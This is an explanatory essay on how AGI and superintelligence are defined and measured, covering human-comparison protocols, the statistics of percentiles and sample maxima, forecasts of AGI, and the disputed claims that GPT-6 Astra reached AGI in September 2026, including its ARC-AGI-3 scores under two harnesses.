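Burnell and colleagues chose a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of an American high-school education as their human comparison group. They set this level of schooling because they want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire through education. The group is broader than the skilled adults in DeepMind's 2023 levels, and researchers could test its members, unlike the well-educated adult of Hendrycks and colleagues.

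The protocol doesn't name a country or a language, though, and the effect of its schooling rule depends on how many adults finish secondary school. The rule hardly changes the sample where nearly everyone finishes. But if only half of adults finish, and they all outperform those who didn't, the median person in the sample is at the 75th percentile of the whole adult population.

Researchers also can't always test people and machines under the same conditions. A language model receives text directly, while a person has to see the letters first. Burnell and colleagues consider the model's task an easier version of reading, and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page.

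They leave open how to turn results on several tasks into one score for a faculty. The simplest way is to add them up. They think an item-response model might work better, because it estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty together. In its most basic form:

Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Someone with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, it allows a fairer comparison than simple percentages between people who answered different questions. On ARC-AGI-2, for example, participants tried different puzzles, so someone who scored 60% may have been better than someone who scored 70% on easier ones.

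Burnell and colleagues ask testers to report the uncertainty in each score, which can come from poorly written tasks, tasks that measure the wrong faculty, and models that answer differently each time. They also recommend measuring speed separately, and they don't think a good profile can replace testing a system on the job it will do.

### What the Kaggle contest produced

Burnell and colleagues announced a contest to fill the gaps in existing tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. It offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries were due by 16 April 2026. The two best in each category would receive $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each.

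One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition by two researchers at the company Eros Innovation. According to the company's press release, *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), GAUGE checks how well a model judges its own confidence in mathematics, logic and factual questions, and whether it declines to answer when it is unsure. A model might correctly report only 40% confidence and still answer. The researchers tested eight models, and the press release doesn't mention testing any people. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, another winner, zxsimon, describes entering the contest with a partner and winning a prize for a test of executive functions.

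The contest therefore helped supply tasks for the protocol. The announcement invited entrants to try their tests on leading models but didn't ask them to recruit a representative sample of adults, which is the slow and expensive part of the protocol. Without such a sample, even a well-designed test of metacognition can rank eight models against one another but can't show whether any of them is above the median person.

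No real system seems to have a published profile across all ten faculties. The three profiles in the March paper and the human scores beside them are hypothetical. In November, Oran Kelly, who had announced the first contest with Burnell, introduced another contest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) presents 544 prompts that test whether language models are reliable, but reliability isn't one of the ten faculties.

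### How rare is a person who is above average at everything?

Burnell and colleagues say a system has "significant cognitive weaknesses" if it scores below the median on any of the ten faculties. Few people would avoid this label. Only one in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten if the faculties were independent, and one in 11 if scores followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties.

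To derive the second figure, we can write each score as the sum of two equally important parts, one that a person brings to every faculty and one that is specific to that faculty:

Score on faculty i = G + E_i

G and the ten E's are independent draws from the same bell curve, centred on zero. A person is above the median on faculty i if G + E_i is greater than zero, which means E_i is greater than −G. The person is above the median on all ten faculties only if −G is lower than all ten E's. Because the curve is symmetrical, −G acts as another independent draw from it. Each of the eleven draws is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that −G is the lowest is exactly 1 in 11.

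The result depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation between each pair of faculties | Share of people above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.8 | About 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

The rows for correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 are probably the most realistic. In people, the first component typically captures 40 to 60% of the variation in test scores, which corresponds to correlations between about 0.33 and 0.56 for ten equally correlated tests.

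At least nine out of ten educated adults would probably have a "significant cognitive weakness" by the standard for machines, yet most of them hold jobs and run households. People can choose work that suits them. Someone with a poor memory for faces can avoid becoming a receptionist, but a company may use the same model as a receptionist, a tutor and a bookkeeper. This is a reasonable argument for requiring more of a general system than of a person, but a system that meets that standard has done better than the average human.

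Someone who is close to average at everything is even rarer. In 1952 Gilbert Daniels, a researcher for the US Air Force, compared ten body measurements of 4,063 airmen and found nobody who was near the average on all ten. If "near the average" on a faculty means scoring between the 40th and 60th percentiles, and the ten faculties are independent, only about one person in ten million would be near the average on all of them.

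Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the top of the protocol's scale, at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, as able to match almost anyone in the sample. If scores on the faculties correlated at 0.5 with one another, only about one person in 100,000 would reach that percentile on every faculty, so a sample of several hundred adults would almost certainly contain nobody with that profile.

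## Smarter than the smartest person: definitions at the top of the human range

If a system performed at the 99th percentile of humanity on some task, 80 million people would still be better at it. Some definitions of AGI and superintelligence are stricter and require a system to match or surpass the best human. These definitions are often worded similarly, with phrases such as "smarter than the smartest human", but they differ on which people a system has to beat, on how many tasks and by how much.

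### Definitions that start at the best human

DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar set one of the strictest bars in *The Coming Wave* (2023). They reserve the term AGI for an AI that outperforms "the smartest humans" at "all human cognitive skills", as Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) quote them in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. An AI that failed to surpass the smartest humans at even one of these skills wouldn't count.

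Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed two levels above humans in 2010. His AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, by any margin. His AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. On Moravec's hardware line, a human has 1,000 times the computing power of a mouse, so AI++ needs about twice the computing power of a human if we measure the gap as a difference, or 1,000 times as much if we measure it as a ratio.

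The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), defines a top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as one that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader of the project's blog complained that such a definition is useless without a test for "virtually". The reader compared it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" as fast as light, since 99% of that speed is much harder to reach than 98%.

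The model's test for a TED-AI is whether it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. This test is easier to pass than the definition suggests, because an AI could pass without matching the best workers in any occupation if those workers hold the other 5% of jobs.

An earlier definition of TED-AI, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, also requires the AI to work at least twice as fast as the experts and cost no more than five times as much. The cost limit was originally half the price of a human. The author raised it after realising that once AI outperforms every expert, wages should fall and computing should become more expensive until employers hardly care whether they use a human or an AI. An AI could then exceed the original cost limit because it outperformed the experts.

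A reader of the post also pointed out that some engineers know their own factory or supply chain in such detail that an AI might need a month of their help before it could replace them. The author now excludes this kind of narrow experience from the comparison. This is sensible, since a brilliant new employee would need the month too, but it makes "better than any expert" mean "better than any expert who is new to the job".

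### Elon Musk's deadlines

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has repeatedly predicted when AI will surpass the best human. In April 2024 he said that AGI, defined as "smarter than the smartest human", would probably arrive the next year or within two years (BusinessLIVE, 2024). NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) reports a similar forecast at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. In August he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* takes this to include coding, research, legal work and design. Jin's *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* ("AI will surpass humans in all fields by the end of 2027", 2026) covers a further forecast in September.

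| Date of forecast | What AI will do | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | Surpass people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Open |

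Marcus (2026) judges in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the 2024 forecast failed. Musk never specified a test, so a supporter could reply that the models of 2025 already knew more facts than any single person. That defence seems weak, because most people would expect an AI smarter than any human to remember what it learned two days ago, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored zero for long-term memory storage in the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. Marcus twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet, which would at least have forced them to agree on what counts, but Musk did not answer.

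Marcus thinks Musk has essentially just moved the date from 2025 to 2027, but the claim has changed too. An AI can be smarter overall than any one person and still be worse than the best lawyer at law and the best designer at design. An AI that does "anything digital" at a superhuman level has to beat both of them in their own fields.

Musk separately forecasts when AI will surpass everyone combined, and that date has moved less. In April 2024 he said five years, or 2029. In January 2026 he said 2030 or 2031, and in June he again said four or five years, according to Ratnam (2026) in *Elon Musk says AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity*.

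### Three meanings of "the smartest person"

These forecasts and definitions use three different bars:

- One outstanding individual: the system does better overall than any single person.
- The best person at each task: the system beats the chess champion at chess, the best surgeon at diagnosis and so on.
- All people working together: the system beats what a large, organised group can achieve.

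A system can pass the first bar and fail the second. In an invented example, judges mark translations into English out of 100, and the polyglot has the highest average of any living person.

| Translator | Hungarian | Finnish | Korean | Tamil | Zulu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 90 | 85 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 51 |
| System | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Best translator of each language | 98 | 97 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 97 |

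The system is a far better translator overall than any individual, but in each of the five languages it is worse than the best translator. The polyglot also beats it at Hungarian, so the system passes the first bar only because we average the results. A publisher who needs one Hungarian novel translated would still do better to hire the specialist. The bar for people working together is even higher, because a specialist, an editor and a historian can correct one another's mistakes.

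We can use DeepMind's ten cognitive faculties to estimate the gap between an outstanding individual and the best person at each task. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, and that a system is equally good at all ten. To match the highest average among 8 billion people, it would have to be in the top one in 740,000 on each faculty. About 11,000 people would still beat it on each one. These numbers are only illustrative, since the bell curve is a poor guide to such extreme scores, but the gap exists because no one is the best at everything.

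Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as performing at or above top-expert level on essentially all human cognitive tasks. It notes that no human has this type of intelligence, and that only a large group of top experts would have it collectively. TED-AI uses the same standard, while Chalmers's AI+ uses the most intelligent individual as its reference point.

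In Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition, "the smartest humans" could mean a few famous geniuses or the best person at each skill. If it means the geniuses, the bar is low for skills that geniuses tend to neglect. For example, beating Einstein at chess would be much easier than beating the world champion.

The standard of being smarter than everyone together is also ambiguous, because it can mean everyone's abilities added up or what everyone could achieve as a team. In 2024 Musk compared the total computing power of AI with that of all humans. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain has as much computing power as a graphics card that cost about $2,000 in 2025, so 8 billion of these cards would match humanity's total. But this total ignores how well people or machines cooperate, and a badly organised crowd may achieve less than one of its members.

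### Where "From AGI to ASI" draws the line

In *From AGI to ASI*, a paper about how AI might develop after it reaches human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) choose the team as their point of comparison. Most of them, including Legg, work at DeepMind. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with "Competent AGI" in DeepMind's 2023 levels, although that level refers to the median skilled adult. Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, has instead used "AGI" for a system that surpasses the smartest person.

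Artificial superintelligence (ASI), in their sense, outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. DeepMind's level 5 only requires a system to outperform individuals. Genewein and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of group they mean:

- tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts,
- working on a single problem for ten years,
- with the technology and knowledge available in 2010.

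The ASI should also need no more than about a tenth of the time the group would take. For a group of 20,000 people, the system has to do better in one year than the group could in ten, which is 200,000 person-years of work. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies running at once, so the comparison is between two groups.

The 2010 cutoff keeps the human standard fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and with no limit on tools they could win any contest by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. *A breakdown of AI capability levels* uses a similar rule, which lets the human experts use only AI that was available by January 2023. However, both rules compare AI with experts who lack current tools. Somebody who wants to know whether human experts still contribute anything in 2026 needs to test them with the tools of 2026.

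Genewein and colleagues also consider defining an ASI as a system that performs just as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping it. Testers wouldn't need to find the world's best expert, only to check whether adding people improved the result. They prefer the 2010 definition because this one might be much harder to meet and could lead readers to conclude, mistakenly, that people would be obsolete. Even if a system needed no help with its thinking, people would still need to decide which results were worth having.

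A system that performs at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would fall in the wide gap between a median person and 20,000 coordinated experts. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they don't name it. TED-AI probably belongs in the gap too, as does Suleyman and Bhaskar's AGI. Genewein and colleagues argue that finer distinctions are unnecessary for their purpose, because intelligence is a continuum in Legg and Hutter's theory and what matters is that AGI and ASI are far apart on it. This is fair for a paper about possible routes from AGI to ASI, but it would be little help to a regulator who had to decide whether a system in the middle needed a licence.

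### Why the best score in a sample is a poor yardstick

To check whether a system is better than the best human, we first need to know how good the best human is. Testing a random sample doesn't tell us, because the highest score depends on how many people took part. The chance that a sample of n people includes anyone from the top 1% is:

1 − 0.99^n

A random sample of 100 people has a 63% chance of including someone from the top 1%. A 95% chance requires 299 people for the top 1%, 2,995 for the top one in a thousand, and about 3 million for the top one in a million.

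The next table applies this to a test scored like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

| People tested | Chance of including someone from the top 1% | Typical highest score | Range that contains the highest score 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 137 | 128 to 149 |
| 299 | 95% | 142 | 135 to 154 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 148 | 141 to 158 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 157 | 151 to 166 |

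A system that scores 145 would usually beat everyone in a sample of 100 and lose to somebody in a sample of 1,000. The highest score also varies widely between samples of the same size. In samples of 100 people, the highest score has a 90% range of 21 points, compared with about 6 points for the median. Luck makes this worse, because the top scorer often guessed well that day and would score lower on a second attempt.

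This uncertainty is why Burnell and colleagues stop at the 99th percentile instead of requiring a system to match the sample maximum. They are less careful in their illustration, where the caption describes the strongest imaginary system as beating the sample maximum on every faculty. They add that even a highly representative sample probably won't capture the full range of human ability, so a system at the top of their scale would need further scrutiny.

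Testers can avoid random sampling by recruiting the best people directly. This works well in chess, where the top players are well known, but badly for skills such as calming an angry customer, where no competition identifies the best people and the best person alive may never have taken a test.

The AI Futures Project tries to extend the human range mathematically. It imagines an unlimited number of people produced in the same way as the real population and asks what percentile an AI would reach among them. It then converts this percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median. It defines an ASI as an AI that is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

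Suppose the best person in a profession is one in 1,000, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The ASI would have to be 9.3 standard deviations above the median, a level that only about one person in 10^20 would reach, so finding one would take more than ten billion Earths. If the best person is instead one in a million, the requirement rises to 14.3 standard deviations, so it would be much higher for a popular profession than for a rare one. The AI Futures Project corrects for this by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, had trained for the profession. That makes professions easier to compare, but nobody can observe how all those people would have done.

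### Grading systems that outperform everyone

Once two systems both beat every human, percentiles can't separate them. Chess ratings can, because the systems can play each other. A player's expected share of the points is:

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Suppose one program is rated 3400 and another 3600. Against a human at the record rating of 2882, their expected scores would be about 95% and 98%, which makes them look almost equal. In games between the two, the stronger program's expected score would be 76%. Head-to-head contests can therefore measure differences far above the human range without estimating the best possible play.

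A rating is relative to the other players in the pool, so programs' ratings are only weakly comparable to people's if the two rarely play each other. A single number can also hide a weakness. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest Go programs, which could defeat professionals, by using a tactic that another program had found.

Most work doesn't produce a winner automatically, so somebody has to judge it. Genewein and colleagues mention a system, described in 2026, in which AI agents hold tournaments between hypotheses about new medical uses for existing drugs. The winner is the hypothesis the judge prefers, and only experiments can show whether the drug works. When the work is above the human range, human judges may also choose the more persuasive of two arguments because they can't follow either.

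Testing an AI on unsolved problems requires no human sample. If mathematicians have failed for decades to solve a problem, an AI that solves it has done something that a large group of experts couldn't do in that time. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results includes a proposed proof from 2026 of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check doesn't require a mathematician as clever as the prover, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original conjecture.

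Such a proof is strong evidence about one problem but much weaker evidence about general ability, since a system could settle a famous conjecture and still be worse than a good secretary at planning a conference. Some problems stay open because few people have tried them, and a published proof doesn't show how much help the AI had. The result is also all or nothing, so it doesn't show how far above humans the system is.

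Scales of task difficulty give more detail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) links a task's level to the number of people we would have to ask before someone got it right. The level is the lowest l for which at least 95% of samples of 10^l people contain a correct answer. (The paper says the highest l, but it must mean the lowest, because any larger sample would pass too.) A task that one person in 100 can do is at level 3, because a sample of 100 people has only a 63% chance of including someone who can do it, while a sample of 1,000 almost certainly includes someone. Romero and colleagues' 2026 proposal uses the share of people directly, so it puts the same task at level 2 if the base is 10.

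A difficulty scale can show that a system handles tasks at level 7 and fails at level 8, which is more informative than "better than everyone we tested". But a scale based on the share of people who succeed can't measure difficulty beyond the human range. With 8 billion people and a logarithmic base of 10, a task that only one living person can do is at about level 9.9 on the scale of Romero and colleagues. If nobody can do it, the formula gives infinity, whether the task is slightly or far too hard for the best human. *General Scales* also has 18 written rubrics that describe what makes a task demanding, and researchers could extend these upwards. They would then have to decide how far apart the new levels are without any human results.

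## How the scales judged GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Three days later the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither man said which definition he meant. On the scales in use, Astra either reaches a low level or doesn't qualify for any level.

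### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left users to decide whether the model qualifies. But at the briefing he also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*.

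Brockman was vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A poll can test this prediction because it is about what people will call AGI. In the Cybernews poll of October, fewer than a quarter of the researchers answered that AGI already existed, so for most of that small sample, no model had yet crossed the threshold.

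Brockman had given something closer to a standard earlier in the year, when he put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%". As quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he expected AGI to remain uneven but to have a floor high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra doesn't clearly meet this minimum. According to Business Standard, it scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. These tests may be harder than ordinary office work, but Astra left many of their tasks undone.

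OpenAI's charter also defines AGI, but Brockman didn't appeal to that definition. Business Standard notes that OpenAI doesn't formally claim in its launch materials to have built AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed the term only days earlier as badly defined and irrelevant marketing.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. According to Fortune (2026), he credited Astra and the 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips behind it, after deleting an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition and no further evidence.

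Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived was his second of the year, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* connects it with his interest in selling chips. The first time, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he did have a working definition, which an AI agent would meet if it created an app that went viral, was briefly worth a billion dollars and then faded. R&D World adds that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. An agent could meet his definition with one lucky app and fail at every other task.

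### The replies

On launch day, Gary Marcus called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He was delighted that it builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he has promoted for years. He didn't know how robust this ability was, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world. After Huang's post, Marcus accused him of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted by Forrester).

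Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten very different tasks and proposed that a system able to do eight of them would provide strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had helped write an easier definition, the one based on a well-educated adult. The list is older than Astra, though, so Marcus didn't set the harder standard to exclude this model.

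The AGI Society, a researchers' association with its own conference and journal, published a longer reply on 10 September. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. It then compares Astra's results with proposals made since 1950, including Turing's imitation game, a test that requires a robot to make coffee, DeepMind's levels, and Marcus and Brundage's tasks. It had only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain.

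The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's work. A company's impressive results from several models don't show that any one of them can do everything the group can. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had helped to formalize and check it.

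Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI several years earlier than Huang does. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Like DeepMind's 2023 table, he separates how general a system is from how well it performs. He therefore counts the first language models as general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator as narrow despite its superhuman arithmetic. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's systems still fall short because they have to be trained on the whole internet, while a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do, from far less data.

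### One model in two harnesses

The best evidence for the AGI claims came from ARC-AGI-3. In this test, a system plays a simple game it has never seen, without instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions it takes. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

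ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores and explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long conversations so that earlier work remains available. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

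| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same test, depending on the harness and the reasoning effort. The harness mattered more. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, at about $17,000 to $23,000 a run against $26,000 to $50,000. If a scale required a score of 90% on this test, Astra would reach the level in the Provider Adapter but not in the Standard harness. A statement of a system's level is therefore incomplete without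 the harness, and sometimes without the effort and the budget too.

Neither harness matches the conditions the human participants had. In the Standard harness, Astra remembers little from one move to the next beyond what is in its written notes. The participants remembered their previous moves, as Astra does in the Provider Adapter, but they had no scratch pad.

ARC Prize thinks the two scores measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the test under those conditions. The other harness shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. Burnell and colleagues would probably prefer the second score, since their protocol tests model and harness together. So two organisations that both want a careful comparison with people could disagree by 37 points about Astra's score.

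Astra's 99.9% reflects a better model as well as a different harness, so the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. Early coverage, including the site's own, compared that score with 7.8% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a huge improvement. In July OpenAI had found that retaining Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations roughly tripled its score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's 99.9%.

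But a harness can also raise a rival model's score. The Next Web reports that one built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Anyone who considers Astra's 99.9% proof of AGI would have to explain why Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness isn't AGI too.

Sources disagree on whether the comparison was open to everyone. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published in October, calls the Provider Adapter inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says it relies on documented features that any developer can use. Both could be right in a sense, because any developer can switch on the features for OpenAI's models, but a competitor has to build an equivalent for its own.

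The human comparison is better than usual for an AI test because ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up or got stuck, so the comparison may understate how many people Astra outperformed. For example, if ten people try a level and four finish, a system that beats the median finisher has done better than eight of the ten.

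Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, wrote in OpenAI's launch post that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". This claim covers only the benchmark, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra meets this definition. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

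### Applying each scale

ARC Prize published its own verdict on Astra. The other verdicts in this table are inferences from each scale's wording and the available evidence.

| Scale | Reference group | Tasks | Combining rule | Grader | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-level | Cats | Understanding the physical world, memory, reasoning, planning | None | None named | Explores and plans well in simple games | Inferred: impossible to place |
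| DeepMind's 2023 levels | Skilled adults | Non-physical tasks, including learning | Most tasks | None named | Excellent at mathematics and hacking, mixed at office work | Inferred: level 1, possibly level 2 |
| OpenAI's five levels | Mostly none; a person with a doctorate at level 2 | A different kind of work at each level | None | OpenAI | Uses software and has helped with mathematical research | Inferred: level 2 or 4, depending on the wording |
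| Well-educated adult | An ideal adult | Ten abilities | Average | Anyone | Results from other tests | Inferred: below 100%, so not AGI |
| 2026 percentile profile | Representative adults with a secondary education | Ten faculties | None; one percentile per faculty | Tester, with an independent audit | ARC-AGI-3, with about 500 people | Inferred: no profile yet |
| Best human | The smartest people | All cognitive skills | Every skill | None named | Near-perfect scores on a few hard tests | Inferred: not reached |
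| ARC Prize's definition | People in general | Any skill a person can acquire | Every skill | ARC Prize | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Published: no claim of AGI |

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which requires exploration and planning, are some evidence about the abilities LeCun lists for the cat scale. But the benchmark's games are grids of coloured cells, and skill at them doesn't show that a system could judge a jump or keep track of a mouse behind a sofa. Nobody has tested Astra and cats on the same tasks, so any placement of Astra on this scale is a guess.

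DeepMind's levels are difficult to apply because Astra's test results are percentages of tasks, while the levels use percentiles of people. Astra completed 41.4% of the workflows in AutomationBench, which would put it above the median office worker if that worker completed 30% under the same conditions, but far below if the worker completed 80%. There is less doubt in mathematics, because Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that most people with a mathematics degree could not solve. Astra may well reach Level 2, but because that level covers most tasks, showing this would require the scores of skilled adults in perhaps dozens of occupations.

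Forrester is more confident, declaring in the headline of its post that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent". "Competent" is also DeepMind's name for level 2. A person who accepts that level for Astra could agree with Huang or insist on a higher bar for AGI.

Anyone who agrees with Huang about Astra should probably count some of its competitors as AGI too. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, gave Astra 61 on its general index at launch, the same as the model Astra replaced and five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The company rebuilt the index with harder tasks the next day, so the ranking may not have lasted. But it's hard to see how AGI could have arrived with Astra in particular if another model was already at least as good overall.

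Astra's level on OpenAI's own scale depends on which version of the scale we use. The company's document defines level 4 as AI that can aid in invention. Fried reports that Astra helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers, which puts it at level 4 if mathematics counts as invention. In press accounts of the scale, level 3 requires several days of work for a user. Astra's 40-minute tasks on OSWorld 2.0 are too short to show that, so by this version it is still at level 2. A log of Astra working unattended for a week would help settle this more than another benchmark. There is even less evidence for level 5, an AI that does the work of an organisation.

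We don't have a published full run of the tests that place Astra on the well-educated adult's scale. If Astra still gets zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did, it can't score above 90% even with full marks in everything else. Brockman would dispute the zero. He told Stratechery that as long as a system can learn and adapt, it is a detail whether it remembers things in its weights or by writing them on a scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues, who don't allow external tools in their memory tests, would call the scratchpad a workaround. The argument over the two harnesses is also largely about whether good notes count as memory.

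Astra gets another four points if its rate of false answers on the SimpleQA test is below 5%. OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal benchmark, while Artificial Analysis measured 51% on its own test, down from 92% for the previous model. These tests use different questions, and neither is SimpleQA, so we can't tell whether Astra would get four points or none.

The percentile profile lacks results from a representative sample of adults tested on the same tasks as Astra. ARC-AGI-3 covers some of the ten faculties, mostly learning, planning and problem solving, and Astra would probably score above the median adult on those in its better harness. But the benchmark provides almost no evidence about hearing or social cognition.

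Suleyman and Bhaskar require AGI to beat the smartest people at every cognitive skill, so one clear failure disqualifies a system. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that the model does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is one man's impression, but a system that surpassed the smartest humans at everything ought to have surprised him. The weaker claim that Astra is better overall than any single person is more plausible, because no one person can do research mathematics, find flaws in a web browser and draft a contract. To test that claim, someone would first have to decide how to average such different skills.

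### Who grades, and what they gain

Huang's company sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and he promised 400,000 more of them in the same post that announced AGI. Marcus publicly asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Fortune, though a cryptocurrency executive called Huang the "most credible referee". On the same day, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026)).

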